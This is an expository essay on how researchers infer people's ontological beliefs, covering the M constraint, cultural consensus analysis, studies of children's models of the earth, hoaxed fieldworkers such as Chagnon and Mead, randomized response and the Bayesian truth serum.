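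The judgements form a tree only if they follow a rule that the philosopher Fred Sommers called the M constraint. If $S(p)$ is the set of things that a predicate $p$ spans, then for any two predicates $p$ and $q$:

$$S(p) \cap S(q) = \varnothing \quad \text{or} \quad S(p) \subseteq S(q) \quad \text{or} \quad S(q) \subseteq S(p)$$

The two sets either have no members in common, or one lies inside the other. The rule forbids a case where one thing takes only $p$, a second takes both $p$ and $q$, and a third takes only $q$. Lines drawn from the three things up to their predicates would form an M.

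Unlike Quine's test, this method could detect whether the stranger on the train had come to think of the ghost as a recording in the walls. "The ghost is ten minutes long" might start to make sense to them and "the ghost is lonely" might start to sound odd, which would mean the ghost had moved to another branch.

Keil found that adults' judgements formed a strict hierarchy. Children's judgements did too, but their hierarchies were far simpler, with fewer distinctions between kinds of thing. He also showed that children could use the hierarchy to quickly infer which descriptions made sense. He proposed that the M constraint is innate and guides children as they learn about the world.

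In 1983 the psychologists Gerard and Mandler challenged the use of judgements about odd sentences as evidence of ontological knowledge. A child who accepts "the idea is tall" may lack a category of abstract things, but may also be picturing a tall person who has an idea, or may just want to agree with the adult. (Interviews about the shape of the earth also raise the question of how much the wording affects the answers.) Russell and Hallowell, in *Up and Down the Ontological Tree*, report that the results depend heavily on the method. Judgements about odd sentences suggest that young children's ontological knowledge is very primitive. Their knowledge seems well developed when researchers teach them a new word for one thing and check which other things they apply it to. However, this second method uses pictures, which the child may be matching by appearance. Keil's simple trees are therefore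 not good evidence that young children lack the missing categories.

The M constraint is also open to doubt. Schmidt and colleagues cite the psychologist Susan Carey among those who have pointed out that it may have many exceptions. A book seems to be an exception. A brick can weigh two kilos but can't contain a contradiction, and an argument can contain a contradiction but has no weight, yet a book can both weigh two kilos and contain a contradiction. A defender of the constraint can say that "book" names two things, a lump of paper and a text. That may be right, but a defender who uses the constraint to decide that there are two things can't also count the book as evidence for the constraint.

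Schmidt and colleagues' own work bears on whether the constraint must be innate. They wrote a program that uses only how often each predicate occurs with each thing, mostly in true combinations, to predict which other combinations would make sense. With little data, it produced simple trees, and it added branches as the data grew, much as Keil's children did with age. In another test, they compared a model with the M constraint and one without it. Data with a tree structure favoured the first, and data without one favoured the second, so a learner could in principle discover the constraint from experience.

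The researchers generated all these data artificially, however, so the results show what a learner could do but don't establish how children learn. The program also had trouble when few of the sensible combinations were true. With 30% of them true, it scored about 0.6 out of 1 for recovering the sensible ones, even after 100,000 observations. This would matter to a listener trying to build someone's tree from ordinary conversation, where people seldom mention combinations that are sensible but untrue, such as blue bananas.

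### When informants disagree

The vine tests describe one person. A researcher who wants to know what a community thinks has to combine answers from people who disagree and who differ in how much they know, usually without an answer key. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both the key and each person's knowledge from the pattern of agreement among the answers. The University of Manchester's *What is Cultural Consensus Analysis?* compares this to reconstructing a test's lost answer key from the answers of the people who know most.

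James Boster had already used agreement in this way among the Aguaruna of Peru. He led people through gardens and asked at each plant, "What kind of manioc is this?" Those who agreed most with other people also gave the most consistent answers when he retested them, which suggests that they knew the plants and were not guessing.

In the formal model, an informant's competence $D$ is the probability that they know the answer to a question. If they don't know, they guess among the $L$ possible answers, with a $1/L$ chance of being right. Someone with a competence of 0.7 who faces five options will therefore answer correctly with probability $0.7 + 0.3/5 = 0.76$.

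Two informants, with competences $D_1$ and $D_2$, can give the same answer in several ways:

- Both know it, with probability $D_1D_2$.
- The first knows it and the second guesses it, with probability $D_1(1-D_2)/L$.
- The second knows it and the first guesses it, with probability $D_2(1-D_1)/L$.
- Neither knows it and both make the same guess, right or wrong, with probability $(1-D_1)(1-D_2)/L$.

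Adding these up, most of the terms over $L$ cancel, and the probability $M$ of a match is:

$$M = D_1D_2 + \frac{1-D_1D_2}{L}$$

The researcher can observe $M$ by counting matches, and rearrange the formula to get the product of the two competences:

$$D_1D_2 = \frac{LM-1}{L-1}$$

Suppose two people answer a set of true-or-false questions, so that $L = 2$, and agree on 82% of them. Then $D_1D_2 = 2 \times 0.82 - 1 = 0.64$. If they are equally competent, each has a competence of 0.8. But the match rate would be the same if one knew all the answers and the other knew only 64% of them.

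A third informant settles the matter. If this person agrees with each of the others 74% of the time, both of the new products are 0.48. The first informant's competence is then:

$$D_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.48}{0.48}} = 0.8$$

The second informant's competence is also 0.8, and the third's is 0.6. Larger groups give more equations than unknowns. Real answers never fit all the equations exactly, so the researcher looks for the competences that fit best.

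The next step is to work out the answers, giving more weight to people who know more. Suppose that someone with a competence of 0.8 says "true" and someone with a competence of 0.2 says "false". The first is right 90% of the time and the second 60%, once lucky guesses are included. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability of "true" is:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6} \approx 0.86$$

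On a true-or-false question, one informant with a competence of 0.8 outweighs five with a competence of 0.2.

Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who took a 40-question general knowledge test. The competences they estimated without the answer key correlated at 0.93 with those they calculated from the students' scores. The method recovered 39 of the 40 answers. The exception was "Burton is the last name of the movie actor who portrayed Spartacus", which is false, although most students thought it was true. When they used only four students, two of them weak, the method recovered 37 answers.

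The Spartacus mistake matters less to an anthropologist than to an examiner, because in fieldwork the "correct" answer is whatever the community believes. If the method marks "there are ghosts" as true in some village, researchers have learned something about the villagers' ontology, but not whether ghosts exist.

### What the consensus model assumes

The model assumes that a single answer key applies to everyone and that people answer independently, so their answers match only because of what they know or by lucky guessing. It also assumes that each person has the same competence on every question and, in effect, that the questions are equally hard. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that even fairly large departures from this last assumption did little harm.

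To check for a common key, the researcher takes the table of agreement between every pair of informants, corrects it for guessing, and looks for separate patterns, or factors. If everyone draws on the same key to varying degrees, the first factor should explain several times as much of the variation as the second, and every informant should score positively on the first. A negative score means that an informant's answers run against the main pattern, which ignorance alone wouldn't produce.

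Romney and colleagues applied the check to Weller's interviews in a Guatemalan town, in which she asked 24 people to classify 27 diseases as contagious or non-contagious. The first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second only 8%, and all the scores on the first were positive. Average competence was 0.82. Everyone agreed, for example, that measles is contagious and arthritis isn't.

Weller had also asked which diseases need "hot" remedies and which need "cold" ones. Many writers had assumed that people across Latin America shared this distinction. The first two factors explained 23% and 20% of the variance, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative scores on the first. To check whether the town contained two groups with different answer keys, the researchers analysed the 12 people with positive scores separately, but those 12 didn't share a key either. They concluded that the informants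 had no coherent set of shared beliefs about which diseases need which remedy. An anthropologist who had interviewed only one of them could have recorded a complete hot-cold system and attributed it to the whole town.

A check can also fail because the questions don't belong to a single subject or because something went wrong in the interviews. The model suits only some kinds of question. *Culture as Consensus* excludes questions about personal preferences, which have no common answer, and *Cultural consensus theory* notes that the formal version handles only categorical answers, such as true or false. An informal version makes fewer assumptions.

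Passing the check is not conclusive either. If everyone in a village had asked the same elder what to tell the visitor, their answers would match closely and a single strong factor would appear. The model would estimate high competence for all of them, and the answer key it recovered would be the elder's. The model also counts two people's answers as a match when both answer "true" to "there are ghosts" but mean different things by "ghost".

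## How much does the answer depend on the question?

Checking whether informants agree won't reveal a badly worded question, because they all answer the same wording. A long dispute about children's ideas of the earth shows how much wording can matter. The children had no obvious reason to lie and spoke the interviewers' language, so they seemed to meet at least two of the three preconditions.

### Sixty children and six earths

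Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, asked American schoolchildren about the shape of the earth and got answers that seemed inconsistent. Many children said that the earth is round but also that it has an end or edge people could fall from. Vosniadou and Brewer thought most of these contradictions would disappear if the children were consistently describing something other than a globe, such as a disc, which is round and has an edge.

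They called such a picture of the earth a mental model, meaning a picture that a person can inspect in the mind to work out answers. According to *Constraints on Knowledge Acquisition* (Vosniadou and Brewer, 1993), the sample was 60 children from a school in Urbana, Illinois. There were 20 each from the first, third and fifth grades, with average ages of about 7, 10 and 11. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes and included 15 questions about the earth's shape. The children also drew the earth, the sky and where people live.

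Some questions were factual, such as "What is the shape of the earth?" A child can repeat "the earth is round" without a clear idea of what it means. Others were about things children are seldom taught, such as where you would end up if you walked for many days in a straight line. Vosniadou and Brewer (1994), in *Mental Models of the Day/Night Cycle*, explain that unfamiliar questions can reveal the model a child uses to generate an answer.

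To assign the models, the researchers drew up a list of possible earths and worked out how a child who believed in each one would answer. Someone with a flat earth in mind should say that people live only on top and that there is an edge. Someone with a spherical earth in mind should say that people live all around it and that a long walk leads back to the start. If a child's answers fitted a pattern, the child got that model. The researchers also allowed each child one "acceptable deviation", an answer that didn't fit but might have come from a misunderstanding. The counts in the 1993 paper add up as follows:

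| Model | What the child supposedly believes | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | People live all around the outside of a ball | 23 |
| Hollow sphere | People live on flat ground inside a ball | 12 |
| Dual earth | People live on a flat earth, and a second, round earth is up in the sky | 8 |
| Flattened sphere | People live on the flat top and bottom of a ball | 4 |
| Disc | The earth is flat and round | 1 |
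| Rectangle | The earth is flat and has corners | 1 |
| No consistent model | | 11 |

Vosniadou and Brewer assigned a coherent model of the earth to 49 of the 60 children (82%), and 26 of those children had a wrong model. They explained the wrong models by two assumptions that children bring from everyday life: the ground is flat, and unsupported things fall. A child who hears that the earth is a ball can keep both assumptions by adding a second earth in the sky. A child who pictures the earth as a hollow sphere can keep the ground flat and people from falling off, but has to accept that the earth itself needs no support.

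The best evidence for these models came from separate questions about day and night. Scorers classified each child's account of where the sun goes without knowing which model of the earth the child had been assigned. None of the ten children assigned a disc, rectangular or dual earth had a consistent account in which the earth moves or the sun goes round to its other side. We would expect this if the children thought the ground went all the way down, but also if they took "the earth" to mean the ground and described what a person standing on it sees.

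The anthropologist Tim Ingold discusses one such case from the 1992 interviews. Darcy, a nine-year-old, said that the earth was round, then seemed to contradict herself when the interviewer used "earth" to mean the ground. Ingold argues that she was consistent, since she was contrasting a round earth with flat ground. A child who uses one word for both the planet and the ground can easily seem to believe in two earths.

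### Three plastic earths

*Children's understanding of the earth in a multicultural community* (Nobes, Moore and colleagues, 2003) objected to the coding as well as to the use of drawings. Vosniadou and Brewer derived their list of models partly from the answers they then classified, and revised the expected patterns when answers didn't fit. They counted some children as believing in a spherical earth even though those children said that we look up to see it. Coding this flexible can make answers seem more consistent than they are.

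Nobes and colleagues suspected that children know scattered facts about the earth and have no overall picture until they learn the scientific one. They interviewed 167 children aged 4 to 8 in East London, and replaced drawings with three plastic models: a ball, a ball with a flat top, and a disc. The children answered four forced-choice questions, in which they had to choose between answers that the interviewer offered:

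- Which model shows how the world really is? (85% chose the ball.)
- Would you fall off the edge of the world if you walked for many days in a straight line? (67% said no.)
- Can people live all over the world? (71% said yes.)
- Is the sky all around, or only on top? (53% said all around.)

There are $3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 24$ ways to answer the four questions. If children have coherent models, a few of these combinations should be much more common than chance would make them. If children have only scattered facts, each answer should be independent of the others. The probability of a combination is then the product of the probabilities of its answers:

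$$P(\text{all four correct}) = 0.85 \times 0.67 \times 0.71 \times 0.53 \approx 0.21$$

Of the 162 children in this analysis, 44 (27%) got all four right. 36% gave a combination that matched one of the 1992 models, against 31% expected by chance, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Only one child gave the full set of flat-earth answers. None chose both the ball and the disc, as a child who believed in two earths might.

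This is good evidence that most of these children did not have a coherent model of a flat earth. It is weaker evidence that they had no model at all, since four questions can't reveal much structure and some of the groups were small. The youngest children's answers also matched chance least closely, so their ideas may have been somewhat coherent.

Language affected the results too. About half of the children came from Gujarati-speaking families, and they were more likely than their white classmates to say that you could fall off the edge of the world. The difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for English vocabulary. An interviewer who overlooked vocabulary could have mistaken a gap in it for a difference in belief.

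Drawings also cause problems, because young children find it hard to put a solid object on flat paper. Nobes and colleagues cite a study in which children drew the earth and, two weeks earlier or later, chose among plastic models. For most children, the drawing had little or no relation to the choice. But difficulty with drawing can't explain all the results. When other researchers had Indian children model the earth in clay and choose among ready-made shapes, they still found hollow spheres and discs, though no dual earths.

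Panagiotaki, Nobes and Banerjee (2006), in *Children's representations of the earth*, compared the methods by testing 59 six-year-olds with either open or forced-choice questions and either drawings or solid models. Open questions and drawings each increased the number of children who seemed to have a naive mental model, meaning a coherent but unscientific one. Forced-choice questions with solid models produced more correct answers, more scientific mental models and more inconsistent ones.

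### Does a forced choice give away the answer?

Vosniadou and her colleagues had replied to this kind of criticism in 2004 with an experiment reported in *Modes of knowing and ways of reasoning in elementary astronomy*. They asked 72 first and third graders in Athens either open or forced-choice questions. Most of the children who were asked open questions fit a small number of coherent models, much as in 1992, but the forced-choice questions gave a different result. The researchers concluded that the two methods draw on different forms of knowing.

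Critics say that forced-choice questions supply the scientific answer. A child who has seen a globe at school can point to the ball because it looks familiar, without being able to draw any conclusions from its shape. The questions could also make a child with a coherent view look confused. A girl who thinks that people live on flat ground inside a ball might choose the ball and then say that the sky is only on top, and the researchers would record her answers as inconsistent.

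Either open questions create naive models that children don't have, or forced-choice questions hide models that they do have. Both would produce the same difference in results, so comparing the methods can't show which is true. To find out, researchers need to try the questions on people whose beliefs they already know.

### Asking people who already know

Nobes and Panagiotaki (2009), in *Mental models or methodological artefacts?*, gave 484 adults either the original children's task or a version with clearer wording. Many adults who got the original gave the same "naive" drawings and answers as the children, while those who got the clearer version gave substantially fewer. In an earlier study by the same researchers, some adults drew flat, dual or hollow earths and said in interviews that the task had confused them, because they found "earth", "sky" and "edge" ambiguous or couldn't fit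 the earth, the sky and people into one picture.

Some of those adults may have had only a vague understanding of the earth. Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki (2022), in *Astronomers’ representations of the earth and day / night cycle*, ruled this out by giving a French version of the original questions to 44 researchers at the Paris and Toulouse observatories, 27 of them professional astronomers and the rest postgraduate or postdoctoral students. The questionnaire listed the children's usual answers as options, and participants could choose more than one or write their own.

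| Question | Answer that counts as scientific | Most common other answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the shape of the earth? | Round like a ball: 19 | Oval like a flattened ball: 24 |
| Where do people live? | All around the earth: 17 | Only on top of the earth: 29 |
| Where would a long straight walk end? | Back where I started: 35 | Somewhere else: 10 |
| Is there an end or edge to the earth? | No: 25 | Yes: 21 |
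| What is below the earth? | Sky or space: 16 | Ground: 17 |

Altogether, 42% of the astronomers' answers and drawings about the earth counted as unscientific. Nobes and colleagues then applied the 1992 coding rules to the 42 astronomers who had drawn a picture. When an astronomer had given several answers, they coded the most and least scientific sets separately. On their most scientific answers, 18 astronomers had a scientific model of the earth, 13 of them only with an acceptable deviation. On their least scientific answers, only 11 had a scientific model. All the others were coded as "mixed", the category for people with no consistent idea of the earth.

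The astronomers' comments explain why. They had the most trouble with "What is below the earth?", which 41% said was hard to answer. A quarter couldn't tell whether it meant inside the earth or outside it, and a fifth said that "below the earth" makes no sense. One astronomer pointed out that the earth has an end in the sense that its volume is finite, but no edge in the usual sense. Another objected that nobody can walk in a straight line and stay on the ground. A third warned that the questionnaire would lead to "completely erroneous ideas about children's answers".

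Much of the confusion was about point of view. People live all around the earth when seen from space, but on top of it when seen from a street in Toulouse. Both answers are true, and some astronomers gave both, but the coding rules accept only the view from space.

Some of the "mistakes" came from knowing more than the scoring allowed for. The earth is slightly flattened at the poles, so "oval like a flattened ball" is the better answer. Of the 44, 36 said that the sun moves. The original studies counted this as unscientific, but the sun does travel around the galaxy.

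### Clearer questions for children

Nobes and colleagues acknowledge that the astronomers' results don't prove that children misunderstood the same questions. For comparison, they use a 2009 experiment with 6- and 7-year-olds by Panagiotaki, Nobes and Potton, which provides more direct evidence. In that experiment, 42 children got the original questions and 85 got clearer ones. Instead of simply asking for the shape of the earth, for example, the interviewer first asked the child to imagine being an astronaut far out in space, looking at the earth through the spaceship window.

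With the original wording, 31% of the children said the earth is round like a ball, and 62% said it is round like a disc or a circle. With the new wording, 91% said it is like a ball. The researchers also coded 13 of the 42 drawings from the original task as hollow, dual or flat earths, but only 7 of the 85 from the new one.

On the four questions that allow a comparison, 6-year-olds given the new, clearer wording averaged 3.25 correct answers, while professional astronomers given the old wording averaged 2.48. The astronomers lost marks for saying that the earth is a flattened ball. Counting that answer as correct would raise their average to about 3, which is still no better than the children's.

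The new wording also has a weakness, because it tells the child that the earth is something an astronaut can see from far away. A child who believed in two earths would describe the round one in the sky, and the interviewer would never hear about the other. Even with the clearer questions, only 54% of the children had a coherent scientific model, and a quarter still said that a long walk would end at the edge of the earth.

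Some children may well mean it when they say the earth is flat. Nobes and colleagues describe research in Burkina Faso, where traditional stories tell children that the earth is flat and that the sun never appears at night because he quarrelled with the moon. It would be a mistake to reword the question until every child there says the earth is a ball.

The evidence suggests that the original task found many more naive models than children have. It is less clear what the remaining children think. In 2011, Frède and colleagues repeated the original task and, using the original coding rules, found much the same models as in 1992. But they found no evidence of naive models when they tested the same answers statistically for coherence. That favours the idea that these children know scattered facts, though it doesn't rule out that a few of them have a coherent flat-earth model.

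### How much a verdict is worth

A trial on known speakers can also show how far to trust each result. Even on their best answers, 24 of the 42 astronomers (57%) failed to get a scientific model. Suppose that children who understand the earth fail equally often, and that children who don't understand it always fail. A failure is then only $1/0.57 \approx 1.75$ times as likely from a child who doesn't understand as from one who does. A researcher who starts with a 50% chance that a child has the wrong idea should raise that estimate to 64% after the child fails.

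A verdict of "hollow sphere" might be stronger evidence, because none of the 42 astronomers got one. But their true rate could still be as high as about 7%, and the rate is probably higher among people who think about planets less often. In the 2009 experiment, hollow-earth drawings fell from 5 of 42 with the original wording to 2 of 85 with the new one.

The same precaution would work for the polls about haunted houses. Before asking the public, a pollster could ask people who have already explained at length that they don't believe in ghosts. If some of them say yes, then a "yes" from a stranger isn't enough to conclude that the stranger believes in ghosts. But the known speakers should be as similar as possible to the unknown ones. Several astronomers objected that it is meaningless to ask whether something moves without saying relative to what, and the six-year-olds probably didn't share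 that objection.

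## What goes wrong when the speaker is not honest?

Clearer wording doesn't help when a speaker understands the question and chooses to answer it falsely. The damage depends partly on what the lie is about. Someone who has taken your spade and says "your neighbour took it" is lying about a particular fact. A medium who doesn't believe in spirits but says that your grandmother's spirit is in the room is lying about what kinds of thing exist. In the XLab essay, DelRivo draws a similar distinction between ontic and ontological changes of mind, but doesn't apply it to lies.

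A listener can't tell from the words alone whether a lie is about a fact or about a kind. If the stranger on the train says "The ghost was on the stairs again last night", the lie is about a fact if the stranger believes in the ghost but slept soundly, and about a kind if the stranger doesn't believe in ghosts and wants to put off a buyer.

### What a lie gives away

A lie about a fact may seem fairly harmless to someone who only wants a list of kinds. The lie about the spade works only if the hearer understands and believes it, so the liar has to use concepts they both have. The liar also has to know how those concepts fit together: people own spades, neighbours live near enough to take one, and taking it without asking is theft. A listener who later discovers the lie can discard the accusation but keep neighbours, spades and theft on the list of kinds.

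This is mostly right, but Quine's test doesn't explain why. In his notation the lie is:

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,(\text{Neighbour}(x) \land \text{Spade}(y) \land \text{Took}(x,y))$$

The liar thinks this is false, but it would also be false if there were no neighbours or spades anywhere, so rejecting it doesn't commit the liar to the existence of either. We can infer that the liar believes in neighbours because the liar expects the hearer to find the spade missing and go next door to complain, which makes no sense unless someone lives there.

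The medium's plan, by contrast, requires only that the client believe in spirits. The medium must have the concept of a spirit but need not believe in them. The better the medium is at judging clients, the more closely an inventory drawn from the medium's remarks will match what the client already believed.

People also hide beliefs they do have. In seventeenth-century Japan, officials made people step on images of Christ or the Virgin Mary to prove that they weren't Christians. Some secret Christians stepped on the images but still passed their faith on to their children. A spoken denial at least shows that the speaker has the concept of the thing denied, but silence doesn't.

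Telling interviewers what they want to hear takes the least understanding. If an interviewer asks whether there are spirits in the forest and looks pleased at "yes", a polite speaker can keep saying yes without knowing what the interviewer means by a spirit. The argument that lies reveal the speaker's concepts fails here, because the interviewer supplied the concept.

### Five months of false names

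The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon lived among the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon rainforest, and needed to know who was related to whom. His account is in *Yanomamo 3*, a University of Hawaii course page. The Yanomamö use one word for both a father and a father's brother, so kinship terms were too ambiguous and he needed personal names. But the Yanomamö avoid saying the names of dead relatives and prominent living people. Helena Valero, a Brazilian woman who had been captured as a child by Yanomamö raiders, was married to a headman for many years before she learned his name.

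The people of Bisaasi-teri, the village where Chagnon was living, responded by inventing false names for everyone and memorizing them. Chagnon worked in public, thinking this would get him the best information. An informant would whisper a name in his ear, the onlookers would insist that he say it aloud, and everyone would roar with laughter. The person he had named usually looked annoyed, which reassured him that the name was real. He also checked the names with several informants and was pleased to see the inconsistencies disappear.

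After about five months he visited a village ten hours' walk away and mentioned the name of the Bisaasi-teri headman's wife. There was a stunned silence, and then the whole village burst out laughing, because the name was an obscenity. He had also recorded the headman's brother as "eagle shit" and his daughter as "fart breath", and he had to throw away almost all of his genealogies.

The annoyance was no evidence that the names were real, because people would be as annoyed by an insult as by hearing their real names, which were taboo. The informants' agreement would have been good evidence if they had lied independently, since two people who each pick a false name at random from a list of a hundred will match only 1% of the time. But these informants had learned the same false names, so the consensus model would have rated them all as highly competent.

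Chagnon then interviewed people in private. Informants who didn't know what the others had told him began to agree, and this time the names were real. He started with children's names, then moved on to women's and finally men's, which people guarded most closely. Once several informants had separately confirmed a core of names, he used them to test new informants.

Chagnon still had trouble learning the names of dead ancestors. One old man would look around nervously, grab Chagnon by the head and whisper a secret name into his ear. Chagnon was so grateful that he paid him four times the usual rate. The names were real, but they belonged to dead people from a village so far away that the old man thought Chagnon would never check.

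Chagnon found this out through Rerebawa, a man who had married into the village and fallen out with a family there. Rerebawa was angry enough to call one of his opponents by the name of the man's dead father. When Chagnon asked him about other people's ancestors, his answers contradicted the old man's. An angry informant may have reasons to lie, but Rerebawa knew most of the people in the distant village and recognised where the old man's names had come from. Chagnon had to revise all his genealogies again. From then on he relied more on people who had recently married in, and he checked each village's genealogies in villages on bad terms with it. Such informants are useful because they have little reason to support someone else's lie.

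These were lies about particular people, and Chagnon could have discarded every name and still correctly listed the kinds of people, such as husbands, headmen and mothers-in-law. But enough false reports about individuals can lead to a mistake about kinds. As part of the hoax, informants told him that someone had married his own mother-in-law, which the Yanomamö find horrifying. If nobody had exposed the hoax, Chagnon might have recorded a kind of marriage that the Yanomamö don't allow.

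### Did Samoans hoax Margaret Mead?

The alleged hoaxing of Margaret Mead is more famous than Chagnon's, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Mead, an American anthropologist, worked in American Samoa in 1925 and 1926, and in *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928) she described a society that was relaxed about sex before marriage. The anthropologist Derek Freeman spent decades arguing that she was wrong. He eventually traced her mistake to 13 March 1926, claiming that two Samoan women, Fa'apua'a Fa'amū and her friend Fofoa, jokingly told her that evening that they spent their nights with boys, and that she believed them.

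Freeman's main evidence was a filmed interview from 1987, when Fa'apua'a was 86. In the passage he published, she said that she and Fofoa had pinched each other, told Mead that they went out with boys, and "just fibbed and fibbed to her". She later swore on the Bible that her answers were true.

Shankman (2013), in *The “Fateful Hoaxing” of Margaret Mead*, checked Freeman's account against the records of this interview and two later ones. Freeman had published less than a page from more than 140 handwritten pages. The first interviewer was Galea'i Poumele, a high-ranking chief and Fofoa's son, who thought Mead had portrayed his mother as promiscuous. He told Fa'apua'a that the purpose was to correct Mead's "lies that insult you all". When he asked her what Mead had asked, he included the words "did you ever joke about this?"

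Freeman left out a later exchange in which Poumele asked whether Mead had asked the two women if they had sex with boys at night. Fa'apua'a answered, "Absolutely not." In the second interview, in response to a question Freeman had written, she said she had not told Mead that Samoan girls slept with many young men before marriage. She also gave inconsistent answers about where the joking had happened and whether Mead had needed a translator.

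Even if the women did joke, they could only have misled Mead if she believed them. Shankman cites the anthropologist Martin Orans, who went through Mead's field materials and found no information he could trace to Fa'apua'a. Mead collected her own data on 25 adolescent girls, and by her account over 40% of them were sexually active. Her notes show that she knew about Samoan joking and "recreational lying". Fa'apua'a was a *taupou*, or ceremonial virgin, so if Mead had believed the joke, we would expect her to have written that ceremonial virgins had lovers. She wrote instead that the whole village protected their virginity.

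The historian Peter Hempenstall accepts much of the case against Freeman, but thinks Shankman is too confident that there was no hoax. In a comment published with the article, he points out that Unasa Va'a, who conducted the second and third interviews, believed there had been one. Shankman replies that Unasa wrote in his own notes that Fa'apua'a gave the impression that she was not a good informant for Mead. Hempenstall is right that an old woman's confused answers can't prove that nobody joked with Mead in 1926. But Freeman's claim was much more specific, and it depended on Fa'apua'a's testimony.

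The interviews are better evidence of how a speaker can be led. Fa'apua'a learned from her friend's son that a book had insulted her and her friend, and she gave an explanation of how the book had come to be wrong. She may have been sincere. Before the third interview, Freeman asked Unasa to impress on her how important she had become to anthropologists around the world, which probably discouraged her from taking the story back.

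Mead could have made a mistake without anyone lying to her. Malama Meleisea and Penelope Schoeffel, of the National University of Samoa, think that her data on girls' sexual experience was probably accurate but that she was wrong to say Samoans accepted this behavior. They think Freeman made the opposite mistake by assuming that people behaved as their values required. So two honest informants can seem to contradict each other if one describes the rules and the other describes what people do.

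### Hiding the answer

Chagnon could check a name with other people who knew it, but no one else knows whether the stranger on the train privately believes in ghosts. If the stranger is afraid to say, a researcher can try to make it safe to answer.

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner introduced randomized response, a method for surveying people who might evade a question. *Some Questions on Randomized Response Technique* (2017) quotes his reasons why people do so, including "a reluctance to confide secrets to strangers". According to *Randomized Response*, a Utrecht University website, each respondent gets two statements, such as "I believe in ghosts" and "I don't believe in ghosts". A die roll or coin flip determines which one they answer with "true" or "untrue", and only the respondent knows which it was.

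Let $p$ be the chance of getting the first statement, $\pi$ the share of people who believe in ghosts, and $\lambda$ the share who answer "true". Then:

$$\lambda = p\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi) \quad \text{so} \quad \pi = \frac{\lambda + p - 1}{2p - 1}$$

Suppose people roll a die in private and answer the first statement unless they roll a six. If 42% of them answer "true", the share who believe in ghosts is $(0.42 + 0.83 - 1)/(1.67 - 1)$, or about 38%.

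Individual answers carry some information, so the website's claim that they have no meaning is slightly too strong. In this example, a "true" raises the chance that the person believes in ghosts from 38% to about 75%. A device closer to a coin toss would protect people better but make the estimate less precise. With a fair coin, about half the answers would be "true" whatever people believed, so the researcher would learn nothing.

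DRZE's *Randomized response* describes a survey on doping that used birthdays instead of dice. Anyone whose mother was born between January and April had to answer yes, whether or not they had taken drugs. If a third of the mothers were born in those months and 40% of respondents said yes, about 10% of all respondents would have taken drugs.

Randomised response, which hides individual answers, makes people more honest, but not reliably honest. Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues combined six studies in which researchers could check individual answers, and found that on average 38% were incorrect with randomised response, compared with 49% with other methods. Even when it works well, the method can only estimate how many people in a group believe in ghosts, so it can't produce any one person's inventory.

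### Paying people to tell the truth

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, of MIT, proposed a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check. In his Bayesian truth serum, each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for answer $k$ as:

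$$\text{score}(k) = \log \frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who gave the answer, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted (the $n$th root of the product of $n$ predictions). If 30% of people say yes and the mean prediction was 20%, "yes" scores $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41 with natural logarithms. If 10% say yes, it scores about $-0.69$. The full version also scores people on their predictions, which gives them a reason to predict carefully.

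Weaver and Prelec use a question about whether people have exaggerated tax deductions to explain why this rewards honesty. People who have done it tend to think it is more common than people who haven't done it think it is. They expect the average prediction to be too low, because it includes the guesses of people who have never done it, so they should expect "yes" to be surprisingly common. People who have never exaggerated a deduction should expect "no" to be surprisingly common for the same reason.

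There is good evidence that people treat themselves as a guide to others. In 1977, Ross, Greene and House asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Students who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would agree than students who refused. Psychologists called this a "false consensus", but Robyn Dawes later argued that it can be reasonable, because a person's own opinion is a sample of one and so gives some evidence of what others think.

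The method also works for people who think they are in the minority. Suppose everyone in a village starts out thinking that there is an even chance that 60% of the villagers believe in ghosts and an even chance that only 20% do. A believer treats their own belief as evidence and raises the chance of the 60% figure to three in four, so they predict that 50% will say yes. A sceptic lowers it to one in three and predicts 33%. If everyone answers honestly, the scores are:

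| | If 60% believe | If 20% believe |
|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction for "yes" | 43% | 36% |
| Score for "yes" | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| Score for "no" | −0.34 | +0.24 |

Believers don't know which column they are in, so they have to weigh the two. For a believer, "yes" has an expected value of $0.75 \times 0.34 - 0.25 \times 0.59 \approx 0.11$, and "no" about $-0.19$. For a sceptic, "yes" has an expected value of about $-0.28$, and "no" about $0.05$. Each expects to do better by telling the truth, although a believer who does so will lose if most of the village is sceptical.

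### Claiming to recognise things that don't exist

To test the method, Weaver and Prelec needed questions on which they could catch people out. In their first experiment, 133 people went through a list of names and terms and marked the ones they recognised. A third of the items were invented. Some people earned an extra ten cents for each item they claimed to recognise. Some learned that the truth serum would score their answers and that the top third of scorers would get $25. The rates at which people claimed to recognise items were:

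| Incentive | Real items | Invented items |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 58% | 20% |
| Ten cents per item | 71% | 42% |
| Truth serum | 57% | 14% |
| Both | 57% | 14% |

The serum cancelled out the reward for exaggerating while leaving recognition of real items almost unchanged. To test whether people were only responding to the promise that honesty would pay, Weaver and Prelec paid 27 people according to their serum scores without explaining the scores or asking for honesty. These people claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from the payments. In another experiment, everyone earned money for each item they said they recognised. People who had signed a solemn oath to tell the truth still claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for people scored with the serum.

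The argument that a lie reveals the liar's concepts does not hold for false claims to recognise a word. Someone who claims to recognise the invented word "granine" may have no idea what it is supposed to mean.

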